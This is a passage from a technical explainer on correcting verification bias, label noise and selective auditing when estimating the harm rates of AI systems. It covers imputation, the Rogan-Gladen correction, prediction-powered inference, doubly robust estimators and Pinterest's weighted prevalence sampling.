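Day and colleagues applied both the Begg and Greenes correction and multiple imputation to a prostate cancer screening study. The 403 men in their analysis each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test, and the study offered a biopsy to anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 166 men who had a biopsy, 16 (9.6%) had significant cancer.

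| Method | Estimated share of all 403 men with significant cancer |
|---|---|
| Begg and Greenes | 4.5% |
| Multiple imputation, ordinary logistic regression | 4.7% |
| Multiple imputation, penalised logistic regression | 4.0% |

The close agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring than it looks. Of the 237 men without a biopsy, 220 had negative results on all three tests. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his MRI scan. His biopsy evidently found no significant cancer, since the Begg and Greenes estimate includes no cancers among the 220. If it had found significant cancer, the same formula would have counted all 220 as having it, and the estimate would have been about 59%.

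Day and colleagues say that this one biopsy allows the Begg and Greenes method to hold for their data. It does prevent a division by zero, but one man whom software had singled out is very weak evidence about 220 others. Day and colleagues also repeat the usual recommendation to verify a random sample of people with negative results, which would have been much better.

### Imputation for verification bias

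*Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias* (Harel and Zhou, 2005) proposed filling in the missing disease results by multiple imputation, and reported that this did much better than the Begg and Greenes correction. Its most striking example was a breast cancer test that shines light through the breast. Of 833 women with a negative result, 51 had the definitive test, and seven of those had cancer. The Begg and Greenes correction estimated the test's sensitivity at 28%, while multiple imputation estimated it at about 71%.

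A hand calculation shows that the second figure can't be right under MAR, which both methods assume. About 14% of the verified women with a negative result had cancer. An imputation model that assumes MAR should give the 782 unverified women with a negative result roughly the same rate, or about 107 cases. For the sensitivity to be 71%, only about 12 of them, or 1.6%, could have had cancer. In *Correction*, Harel and Zhou (2008) acknowledged a calculation error in the breast cancer example.

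Comparing imputed and audited rates within each group can reveal such a mistake, as it did in the earlier example of a judge that worked badly outside English. But it can't detect biased selection, because then the two rates will match even though both are wrong.

Later evaluations found little difference between the Begg and Greenes correction and imputation. *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011) took data on 1,292 patients with suspected blood clots, deleted some of the definitive results according to various rules, and tried to recover the right answers. Both methods worked when the analyst knew the rule. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the estimated sensitivity of a breast cancer test fell from 97% to 86% with the Begg and Greenes correction and to 87% with imputation.

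*Correcting for partial verification bias* recommends imputation when the rule for choosing patients is complex or unknown. Imputation can use many more variables, so it is more likely to include the ones that influenced the choice. But if the unknown rule depends on the disease itself in a way those variables don't capture, imputation will be biased too.

Both methods can also be very imprecise when few people with negative results get the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. In it, 400 had a normal scan, and 40 of those had a biopsy. The scan's corrected sensitivity would be 57% if five of those biopsies found disease, 77% if two did, and 100% if none did.

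They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% got the definitive test and selection depended only on the screening result. The 95% intervals for a measure of the test's overall accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. Satisfying MAR therefore isn't enough if the important group has too few labels.

### Selective labels

Computer scientists call a related problem "selective labels", after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The paper's example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may notice things that aren't in the file, such as how the defendant behaves in court. If judges use such information well, the defendants they release are more likely to return than the ones they jail, even among people with identical files. A model trained on the released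 defendants would underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one. An AI company would have this difficulty if it took its labels from its moderation team, because moderators mostly see outputs flagged by existing filters or users. A harm rate estimated from their labels would be too high, and the labels would provide little evidence about the kinds of harm that the filters miss.

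If auditors can see unrecorded information when they choose cases, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which compares the accuracy and fairness of algorithms, derives such ranges. To get single figures, it assumes MAR and strict overlap, both of which a random audit provides.

Some methods for selective labels use disagreements between the people who decide. Some judges release more defendants than others, so their cases include outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. A company could similarly compare auditors who select many outputs with auditors who select few, if it gave them similar batches. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* is about situations where the experts all decide alike. If every auditor would skip the same kind of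 output, the company can't learn about it by comparing them.

### Two recent AI audits

The study by Zeng and colleagues shows how an audit can unintentionally favour some cases. They wanted to know how often users mistreat chatbots, for example by insulting them or trying to bully them into breaking their rules. They searched 1.5 million English-language user messages using a list of word patterns and the results of OpenAI's moderation classifier. At least one relevant signal flagged 3.0% of the messages. An AI judge then labelled samples of the flagged messages to find out how many were real cases. After correcting for false alarms, the team estimated that 0.90% of messages contained mistreatment of the chatbot, with a 95% interval of 0.82% to 0.99%.

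To check the AI judge, one of the researchers labelled 107 of the same items by hand, taking the first rows in each file instead of a random sample. One file held 223 messages that only the moderation classifier had flagged for harassment or hate. The judge labelled 18 of the 223 (8.1%) as aimed at the chatbot, including five of the 22 that the researcher checked (22.7%). Because of their position in the file, messages the judge labelled this way were about 3.3 times as likely to be checked as the others.

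Zeng and colleagues report that finding five or more real cases in the first 22 rows would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005). They put the number of real cases in the file at 18, but at seven in an appendix. The probability is about 2% if there are 18 and about one in 9,000 if there are seven. Neither matches the reported figure, but on either count the first rows don't look like a random sample.

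The researcher and the judge agreed on all 22 messages, so the labels didn't cause the bias. The bias didn't affect the published estimate, because the team used the 8.1% from the whole file. If they had used the 22.7% from the hand-checked rows, the estimate would have been about 1.03%, above the top of their published interval.

Row order also caused a failure of overlap. Another file was sorted by type of mistreatment, so the researcher's check of the word patterns covered only profanity. Jailbreak attempts and sexual coercion, which contributed most to the corrected figures, had no chance of being checked by a human.

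The messages that neither detector flagged are the largest source of doubt. The researcher read 29 of them, all from the first part of the dataset, and found four cases of mistreatment (13.8%). If that rate held for all the unflagged messages, they would add about 13 percentage points to the estimate of 0.90%. Zeng and colleagues don't make that calculation, and 29 messages from one part of the dataset are too few to support it. But the team can't rule out a much higher rate without labelling more of the unflagged messages.

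Park and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose an unrepresentative sample. They wanted to compare automated judges with human raters, so they included extra responses on which the judges disagreed and balanced the numbers of successful and failed attacks. They state that the label proportions in this sample do not estimate how often attacks succeed.

The same caution applies to the judges' accuracy. Among the 132 responses that the human raters found clear, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103, Llama Guard on 102 and HarmBench's judge on 88. The extra disagreements probably make the judges look less accurate than they would be on typical responses, while leaving out the 108 ambiguous responses probably makes them look more accurate. The sample can help show which judge handles difficult cases best, but a company couldn't use error rates from it to correct a harm rate for a whole log.

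## Rare harms and mistaken labels

A company can get a poor estimate of the harm rate even if it chooses outputs at random and labels every one it chooses. If harm is rare, the audit may contain only one or two harmful outputs from most of the log. If the judge or the auditors make mistakes, even a very low false alarm rate can produce more false cases than real ones.

### What one harmful label can support

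In the running example, the auditors found one harmful output among 1,000 unflagged ones. Uncertainty about this group's harm rate makes up more than nine-tenths of the estimate's variance. Three common ways of calculating a 95% interval give quite different answers:

| Method | Harm rate among unflagged outputs | Harm rate of the log, if 30% of flagged outputs are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.51% to 0.89% |
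| Wilson | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.62% to 1.15% |
| Exact | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.60% to 1.14% |

The symmetric interval includes negative harm rates, which are impossible, and excludes some plausible high rates. For example, if 0.41% of the unflagged outputs were harmful, the harm rate of the whole log would be 1.00%, and about one audit in twelve would still find at most one harmful unflagged output.

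The usual interval from Rubin's rules is also symmetric. In 37% of audits like this one, no harm will be found among the unflagged outputs. If the analyst redraws the parameters by bootstrap, nearly all of those audits will give a narrow interval around 0.60% that misses the true rate of 0.698%. Across all audits, the nominal 95% interval would then contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time.

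*Wilson Confidence Intervals for Binomial Proportions With Multiple Imputation for Missing Data* (Lott and Reiter, 2020) adapts the Wilson interval to imputed data. The adapted interval never goes below zero or above one, and in the paper's simulations it could do better than the usual interval. For an audit with several groups, it is simpler to make a few thousand imputations and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the completed logs' harm rates. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, this gives roughly 0.6% to 1.15% in the running example.

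Neither method adds information. The relative standard error of a rare rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of harmful outputs found. Estimating the unflagged group's rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would take about 96 harmful outputs, and at a rate of 0.1% the auditors would have to read about 96,000 outputs to find that many.

### When the audit finds no harm

If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n random outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 unflagged outputs, the limit is 0.3%, so the harm rate of the whole log could be as high as 0.89%.

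Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The same could happen in an audit. If the auditors labelled only 300 outputs in a rare language and found no harm, the upper limit on the harm rate for that language would be 1%, however safe the system was.

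With no harmful labels, both the estimate and the upper limit depend on the imputation model's prior. In this table, the auditors found no harm among 1,000 unflagged outputs, and 30% of the flagged outputs are harmful.

| How the model treats the unflagged group | Estimated harm rate of the log | Upper 95% limit for the log |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | 0.65% | 0.79% |
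| Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.70% | 0.89% |
| Prior worth 5 harmful labels in 5,000 | 0.68% | 0.75% |

The last prior could come from earlier audits. It gives a lower limit than the Beta priors because it adds 5,000 labels' worth of evidence, but it assumes unflagged outputs are as safe as they were in those audits. That assumption is risky if the company has just released a new model.

Sometimes it is better to publish only an upper limit on the rate. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that for some rare violations on Facebook and Instagram, samples contain too few cases for a precise estimate. Meta then reports an upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or 4 views in 10,000. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give that limit.

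Meta cautions that small changes in these limits may not reflect a real change in how common the violations are. An AI company that doubled the size of its audit and again found no harms would halve its upper limit without making its system any safer.

### A judge as predictor and as substitute

A judge can help with rare harms because auditors can use its flags to decide where to look. But using its verdicts to predict human labels is very different from counting them as labels. Comparing the running example's judge with two worse ones that also flag 2% of the log shows why. Auditors label 1,000 random outputs from each judge's flagged and unflagged groups, and the imputation model estimates a separate harm rate for each group.

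| Judge | Harmful among flagged | Harmful among unflagged | Average imputed estimate | Standard error, points | Estimate from counting flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 30% | 0.10% | 0.70% | 0.10 | 2% |
| Less accurate | 10% | 0.51% | 0.70% | 0.22 | 2% |
| Flags at random | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.26 | 2% |

A bad judge makes the imputed estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Counting flags instead gives 2% with all three judges, and a larger log wouldn't correct the error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "impute-then-average" for predicting human labels from a judge's verdicts.

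In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined test conversations with a coffee company's ordering system. The system's built-in quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, so using its verdicts as labels would have given a defect rate of zero. A human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the check could fail a conversation only if the system crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Of the 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, 113 came with a low score for "brand voice", because the judge had no suitable category. An imputation model could still use those scores as predictors despite the wrong label, as long as the audit shows how often each score goes with a real defect.

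### Correcting a judge's count

If a company does count the judge's flags, it can try to correct the total for the judge's errors. The standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, uses two error rates. Let s be the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs that it flags), f its false positive rate (the share of harmless outputs that it flags), and q the share of the whole log that it flags. The flags come from both harmful and harmless outputs, so

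q = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for the harm rate gives

θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the running example, s is 86.0%, f is 1.41% and q is 2%, which gives the correct 0.698%.

When harm is rare, the error in the measured rate depends mostly on f, the judge's false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) works this out for the social network Pinterest. Suppose 0.1% of items break a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If it catches every real violation, the measured rate will be almost double the true one. If it catches 90%, the measured rate will still be 90% too high. Missing real violations lowers the measured rate by at most the share missed, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as violations become rarer.

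The company therefore has to know f very precisely. Suppose it labelled 2,000 outputs drawn at random from the running example's log, used them to estimate s and f, and applied the correction. The standard error would be about 0.32 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.19 it would get without the judge and the 0.16 it would get with imputation. Chen and colleagues also proved that the Rogan-Gladen estimator has a larger variance in large samples than estimators that use the judge as a predictor.

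One advantage of the correction is that it can remain unbiased when the labelled outputs differ from those the judge is used on, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). Suppose the auditors ignored the flag when choosing outputs but were twice as likely to label a harmful output as a harmless one. The labels would still give the right values of s and f, and the correction would give 0.70% on average, while imputation would give 1.12%. If the flag also influenced which outputs they labelled, the correction would generally be wrong too.

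A judge's error rates can also change when the company changes its AI model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges could tell right from wrong answers to biology questions from two different models. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, reusing error rates across models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

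### When the correction rests on a few labels

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant survey participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked such a test on 32 people without HIV and found one false positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated HIV prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the separate study had found no false positives, and about −1% if it had found two.

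*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) also reports negative rates. The study used an AI judge to measure how often four recommendation systems suggested titles that weren't in a catalogue. For films, the judge's rates were between 0.6% and 2.7%, but three of the four fell below zero after the correction. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three human-labelled titles from outside the film catalogue.

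The labels for the 40 films in the catalogue seem to matter more. The published error rates imply that the judge made only one mistake on the 43 films, marking one of these 40 as missing. That is a false alarm rate of 2.5%. Three of the four uncorrected rates are lower than that, so correcting for false alarms makes them negative. The three labels for films outside the catalogue affect how much the correction scales the result, but they can't make it negative.

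Some analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and does this whenever the judge's raw rate is below its false positive rate of 3.2%. In a harm audit, a reader could mistake that zero for evidence that the system never causes harm. Multiple imputation can't give a negative rate because every imputed label is either harmful or harmless, but it can't make up for missing labels.

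### How accurate judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses to harmful requests. People found about 45% of the responses harmful. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the same as sensitivity. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
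|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and stronger ones would probably do better. All four have fairly high precision, but their counts range from 3% to 53%. Checking a sample of a judge's flags wouldn't reveal that it had missed most of the harm.

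Gao suggests multiplying the HarmBench classifier's count by its precision, which gives about 44%, close to the human figure. But precision depends on how common harm is. If only 0.1% of a log were harmful and the classifier's two error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 0.84 to 0.006. The classifier's false positive rate should be much lower on ordinary conversations than on responses to harmful requests, but this test doesn't measure how much lower, so a company has to measure precision on its own log.

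In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used WildGuard to judge whether small language models had refused a request. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses, deliberately including many on which WildGuard and a second judge disagreed, then weighted the results to represent all the responses. WildGuard was right on 76% of the labelled responses before weighting and 88% after. On two sets of adversarial prompts, its precision at identifying non-refusals was only 0.58 and 0.60.

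A second audit covered only adversarial prompts. WildGuard labelled 54.9% of responses as failures to refuse, while the researchers labelled 29.7% that way. WildGuard caught 98% of the real failures, but its precision was 0.53. Using its labels in place of the researchers' nearly doubled the estimated failure rate, even though failures were common in this audit.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

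In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for several rare signs of distress among ChatGPT users. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures significantly.

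According to a footnote, the company has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. The footnote compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, a test that was right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

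The announcement gives no error rates for the detection system. If the 0.15% for suicidal planning is an uncorrected count, the true rate could be 0.05%, with the system catching every real case and wrongly flagging 0.10% of the other users. It could also be 0.30%, with the system catching half the real cases and raising no false alarms. These figures are for users rather than harmful outputs, but a judge's count of harmful outputs, published without error rates, would leave the same doubt.

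### When the auditors are wrong

So far, we have assumed that the human labels are correct. Suppose instead that the running example's auditors find every harmful output but also label 1% of the harmless ones harmful. They would report about 11 harmful outputs among the 1,000 unflagged ones, and 10 of those would be false alarms. The estimated harm rate would rise from 0.70% to about 1.7%, with a symmetric 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.3%. If the auditors instead missed 10% of the harmful outputs and raised no false alarms, the estimate would fall only to 0.63%.

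A false positive rate of 1% is realistic. Dobi and colleagues compared trained reviewers' labels with experts' labels in two policy areas. Using the majority vote of three reviewers instead of one reviewer's label lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one area and 1.3 in the other, so a single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high in each. Reviewers might make fewer mistakes on ordinary chatbot outputs, most of which are obviously harmless.

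The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If every case had a right answer and the clinicians erred independently and equally often in both directions, each would have been wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. This error rate is for difficult mental health conversations, so it doesn't apply to a whole log.

When harm is rare, high agreement between auditors doesn't show that their harmful labels are correct. Two auditors who each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs would agree on about 98% of a random sample, but more than half of the outputs each one flagged would be harmless. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 72 of 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, but only eight conversations were on both lists. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one annotator had missed a real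 defect.

Disagreements between labellers can also be systematic. When the two researchers in the second audit by Chang and colleagues disagreed about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer, the same person chose "refusal" in 27 of 28 cases. They were probably applying different standards. If only one of them had labelled the responses, the result would have depended on which one.

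### Using repeated labels

Meta sometimes has two people review a sample and brings in a third if they disagree. If each reviewer independently flagged 1% of harmless outputs, this would cut the false positive rate to 0.03%, and the estimate in the running example would be about 0.73%. The extra reviews would help much less if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

A check that takes less work is to have an expert review every output that an auditor called harmful. In the running example, that would be about 318 of the 2,000 labels, including the 11 in the unflagged group that matter most. If the expert reviews only these, the estimate can only go down, so the expert should also review a random sample of the outputs that auditors called harmless.

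The imputation model can use repeated labels directly by treating the true label as missing even for audited outputs. The analyst would:

1. Model how likely each kind of output is to be harmful, and how likely each reviewer is to call a harmful or a harmless output harmful.
2. Draw one set of these rates from their posterior distribution.
3. Draw a true label for every audited output, given its recorded variables and its reviewers' labels.
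4. Draw a true label for every unaudited output from its recorded variables alone, count the harmful outputs, and repeat.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Each reviewer's label multiplies the odds of harm by the probability that a harmful output gets that label, divided by the probability that a harmless one does. The table shows the resulting probability of harm if every reviewer catches 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

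| Reviewers' labels | Unflagged output | Flagged output |
|---|---|---|
| One "harmful" | 8% | 97% |
| One "harmful" and one "harmless" | 0.9% | 80% |
| Two "harmful" | 89% | Over 99.9% |

A single "harmful" label is probably a mistake on an unflagged output but almost certainly right on a flagged one. Ordinary imputation keeps human labels fixed, so it treats both labels as certain.

The model needs information about the labels' error rates, because one label per output can't by itself distinguish a harm rate of 1% from a false positive rate of 1%. If two reviewers label every audited output, the labels from the flagged and unflagged groups provide six independent proportions. In principle, these are enough to estimate the six unknowns (a harm rate for each group and two error rates for each reviewer), but only if the reviewers make mistakes independently of each other and each reviewer's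 error rates are the same in both groups.

A safer approach is to have experts settle the correct label for a random part of the audit. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a similar method for medical records, where diagnostic codes are often wrong. Researchers check the true diagnosis for some patients, then use logistic regression to estimate how accurate the codes are. The analyst of an audit could fit a similar regression to predict the expert's label from the first reviewer's label, the judge's score and the other recorded variables, then use it to impute expert labels for the rest of the audit.

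This works only if the experts can agree on what counts as harmful. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree or that a rule set in advance settles their disagreements. A company should write such a rule before the audit, because the choice of rule can change the result more than any statistical correction. Park and colleagues labelled jailbreak responses and found that 24% or 69% were harmful, depending on how they counted the unclear cases.

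## Imputation compared with weighting and prediction-powered inference

An analyst with a random audit can estimate a harm rate without imputing any labels. Survey statisticians often weight the labels they have. AI researchers increasingly use prediction-powered inference (PPI), which takes a judge's average over the whole log and corrects it with the audited sample. Both methods are simpler than multiple imputation, and both give 0.698% on the running example if the analyst accounts for how the auditors chose outputs. Imputation is worth the extra work mainly when the data are messier than in this example.

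### Inverse-probability weighting

In inverse-probability weighting, each audited output counts for as many outputs as it represents in the log. Let π(Xᵢ) be the chance that output i gets a label, and let Rᵢ be 1 if it has one and 0 if not. The estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Rᵢyᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

The auditors in the running example labelled one in 20 of the flagged outputs and one in 980 of the others. Weighting therefore counts each harmful flagged output they found as 20 and each harmful unflagged one as 980, which gives 300 × 20 + 1 × 980 = 6,980 harmful outputs, or 0.698%. Imputation with one harm rate per group does the same calculation in a different order, so it always gives the same estimate in a case like this. Both methods also give the same standard error, about 0.10 percentage points.

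Weighting requires correct audit probabilities but no model of which outputs are harmful. A company that draws its own audit sample knows these probabilities, but if reviewers fail to return some labels, it also has to estimate the chance that a label is returned, usually by regression. Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of output has some chance of being labelled, whereas an imputation model will extrapolate to kinds that have none.

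Weighting does badly when no outputs in a large group are labelled harmful. If the auditors had found no harmful outputs among the 1,000 unflagged ones, weighting would have given a narrow interval around 0.600% that misses the true rate, as imputation by bootstrap does. Imputation with a Beta prior avoids this problem.

### Prediction-powered inference

Let f(Xᵢ) be the judge's prediction for output i, and n the number of audited outputs. The PPI estimate is

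θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)),

where the first sum covers the whole log and the second covers only the audited sample. The second term is the average correction that the auditors made to the judge. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain that the estimate remains valid however bad the judge is, because the corrections remove its average error. But this requires labels that are missing completely at random (MCAR). Otherwise the corrections in the audit aren't typical of the log.

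In the running example, the audited outputs aren't typical of the log. If the prediction is the judge's flag (1 for flagged, 0 for unflagged), its average over the log is 2%. Of the 2,000 audited outputs, the judge flagged 1,000 and the auditors found 301 harmful, so the average correction is (301 − 1,000)/2,000, or about −35%. Adding this to the 2% gives an estimated harm rate of about −33%. The estimate is negative because flagged outputs make up half of the audit but only 2% of the log, so the judge's false alarms get 25 times the weight they should.

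Weighting each correction by 1/π(Xᵢ) solves this. The 700 false alarms in the audit then represent 14,000 in the log, and the one harmful output that the judge missed represents 980. The corrected count is 20,000 − 14,000 + 980 = 6,980, which again gives a rate of 0.698%.

Even with a simple random audit, PPI can be less precise than using the audit labels alone. When only a small share of outputs have labels, PPI is more precise only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the true labels. In the running example, the flag's variance is 0.0196 and twice its covariance with the true labels is 0.0117, so PPI is less precise. With 2,000 outputs drawn at random from the whole log, its standard error would be 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for the labels alone, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

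A later version, PPI++, multiplies every prediction by a factor between 0 and 1 that minimises the variance. The best factor here is about 0.3, which reduces the standard error to 0.16 points, the same as imputation from the flag. When labels are scarce, PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.02 with 2,000 labels and 0.24 with 20.

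### Using the same labels twice

The human labels used to correct the judge must not also be used to train it. Song and colleagues tested what happens when the same labels are used for both. They estimated how house price relates to income, night-time light and road length, using data on 46,418 locations where all four were known. With 1,000 labelled locations and predictions from satellite images, PPI and PPI++ gave narrower 90% intervals than the labels alone, with almost no bias.

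They then trained two versions of their own prediction model, one only on a separate set of labelled locations and the other also on the 1,000 labels that PPI++ would use for the correction. The table shows how often the nominal 90% intervals contained the right value in 200 runs, across the four coefficients.

| Separate training labels | Correction labels kept out of training | Correction labels also used in training |
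|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 91.5% to 94.5% | 91.5% to 93% |
| 4,600 | 89.5% to 91.5% | 70% to 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 95% | 47% to 88% |

In the worst case, the intervals were about a third as wide as those from the labels alone. The model had fitted the reused labels so closely that its errors were much smaller on them than elsewhere, which made the correction too small.

A company would make this mistake if it tuned its judge's prompt on the audit labels and then corrected the judge with the same labels. The usual remedy is cross-fitting. The analyst splits the audited outputs into, say, five parts, trains the judge on four, uses it to predict the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. In the housing data, however, the cross-fitted intervals were sometimes wider than those from the labels alone, unless the model included a very good predictor.

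Multiple imputation also fits its model to the audited labels. Redrawing the parameters for each imputation accounts for this when the model is as small as the one in the running example, but does so less well when the model has thousands of parameters.

### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines a model of harm with weights. If m(Xᵢ) is the model's probability that output i is harmful, the estimate is

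θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [m(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ(yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / π(Xᵢ)].

When the labels are missing at random (MAR), the doubly robust estimator gives the right harm rate in large samples if either the outcome model or the audit probabilities are correct. Weighted PPI uses the same formula, with the judge's prediction as the outcome prediction m. Ordinary PPI isn't doubly robust, as Song and colleagues point out, because it assumes that every output has the same audit probability.

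In the earlier example of a judge that worked badly outside English, an imputation model with no interaction between flag and language estimated a harm rate of 2.24% when the true rate was 1.20%. It imputed about 14,100 too many harmful outputs among unflagged English outputs and about 3,500 too few among unflagged outputs in other languages. Adding the weighted corrections removes a net 10,368 harmful outputs and gives 1.20%. Unweighted corrections would leave the estimate at 2.24%, because the auditors labelled 500 outputs from each group and the model's errors cancel out in a sample with equal groups.

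Weighting can give an imputation model the same protection. If the analyst weights each audited output by 1/π(Xᵢ) when fitting a logistic regression with an intercept, the weighted sum of the fitted probabilities equals the weighted number of harmful outputs. The errors then cancel across the log instead of across the audit, so the model without the interaction also gives 1.20% overall, although its estimates for separate languages would still be wrong.

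Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, rely on the same property. They check whether medical prediction models work equally well for different groups of patients, and use regression to impute the many missing diagnoses. If the regression includes an intercept, the medical model's score and its yes-or-no prediction, the estimates are right in large samples even if the regression is otherwise wrong. In two real audits, imputation cut the variance of the estimates by about half compared with using labelled patients only. They assume the labelled patients are a random sample.

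### What happens under MNAR

When auditors were twice as likely to label harmful outputs in both groups of the running example, imputation gave an average estimate of 1.12% instead of 0.698%. None of the other methods does better (last column).

| Method | What has to be right | Running example | Biased audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited share | MCAR | 15% | 23% |
| Unweighted PPI | MCAR | −33% | −25% |
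| Weighting | MAR, audit probabilities | 0.698% | 1.12% |
| Weighted PPI | MAR, audit probabilities | 0.698% | 1.12% |
| Imputation, one rate per group | MAR, imputation model | 0.698% | 1.12% |
| Doubly robust | MAR, and either the probabilities or the model | 0.698% | 1.12% |

The doubly robust estimate would still be wrong even if the model of harm were correct. If m were exactly 30% for flagged outputs and 0.1% for the rest, the model alone would give 0.698%. But the correction would raise the estimate to 1.12%, because the auditors' labels would contain too many harmful outputs.

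Song and colleagues ran a similar test on the housing data. They made locations with prices above the 60th or 80th percentile two, five or ten times as likely to get a label as other locations. With the 80th percentile cutoff and a tenfold difference, about 71% of the labels would come from the most expensive fifth of locations. All six methods they tried were biased, including the analysis that used only labelled locations, and stronger selection generally made the bias worse. Some estimates came close to the truth, but only by luck. They also warn that comparing the recorded variables of labelled and unlabelled records can't rule out this kind of bias.

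### Weighting in production at Pinterest

Pinterest has used weighting every day for more than a year to measure how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Its target is the share of views that go to violating content, so an item with a million views counts for more than an item with ten. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, the system gives each item a sampling weight

w = C(s + ε),

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses for moderation, and ε is a small positive floor. Each draw picks an item with a probability proportional to w. A risky item is more likely to enter the sample but counts for less once it is there, so the risk score affects the precision of the estimate without biasing it. Items with no score get a stand-in such as the day's median. The floor ensures that every item with at least one view could be picked.

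A large language model then labels the sample. Pinterest doesn't launch a measurement until the model's labels are close enough to a majority vote of three human reviewers, and it keeps sending a random part of each day's sample to people afterwards. The weights correct for how the sample was selected but not for wrong labels. Pinterest normally publishes the model's rate without correcting for its mistakes, but it applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

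For the same number of labels, using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can typically detect a week-to-week relative change of 5% to 6.5%. An audit of a few thousand human labels would detect only much larger changes.

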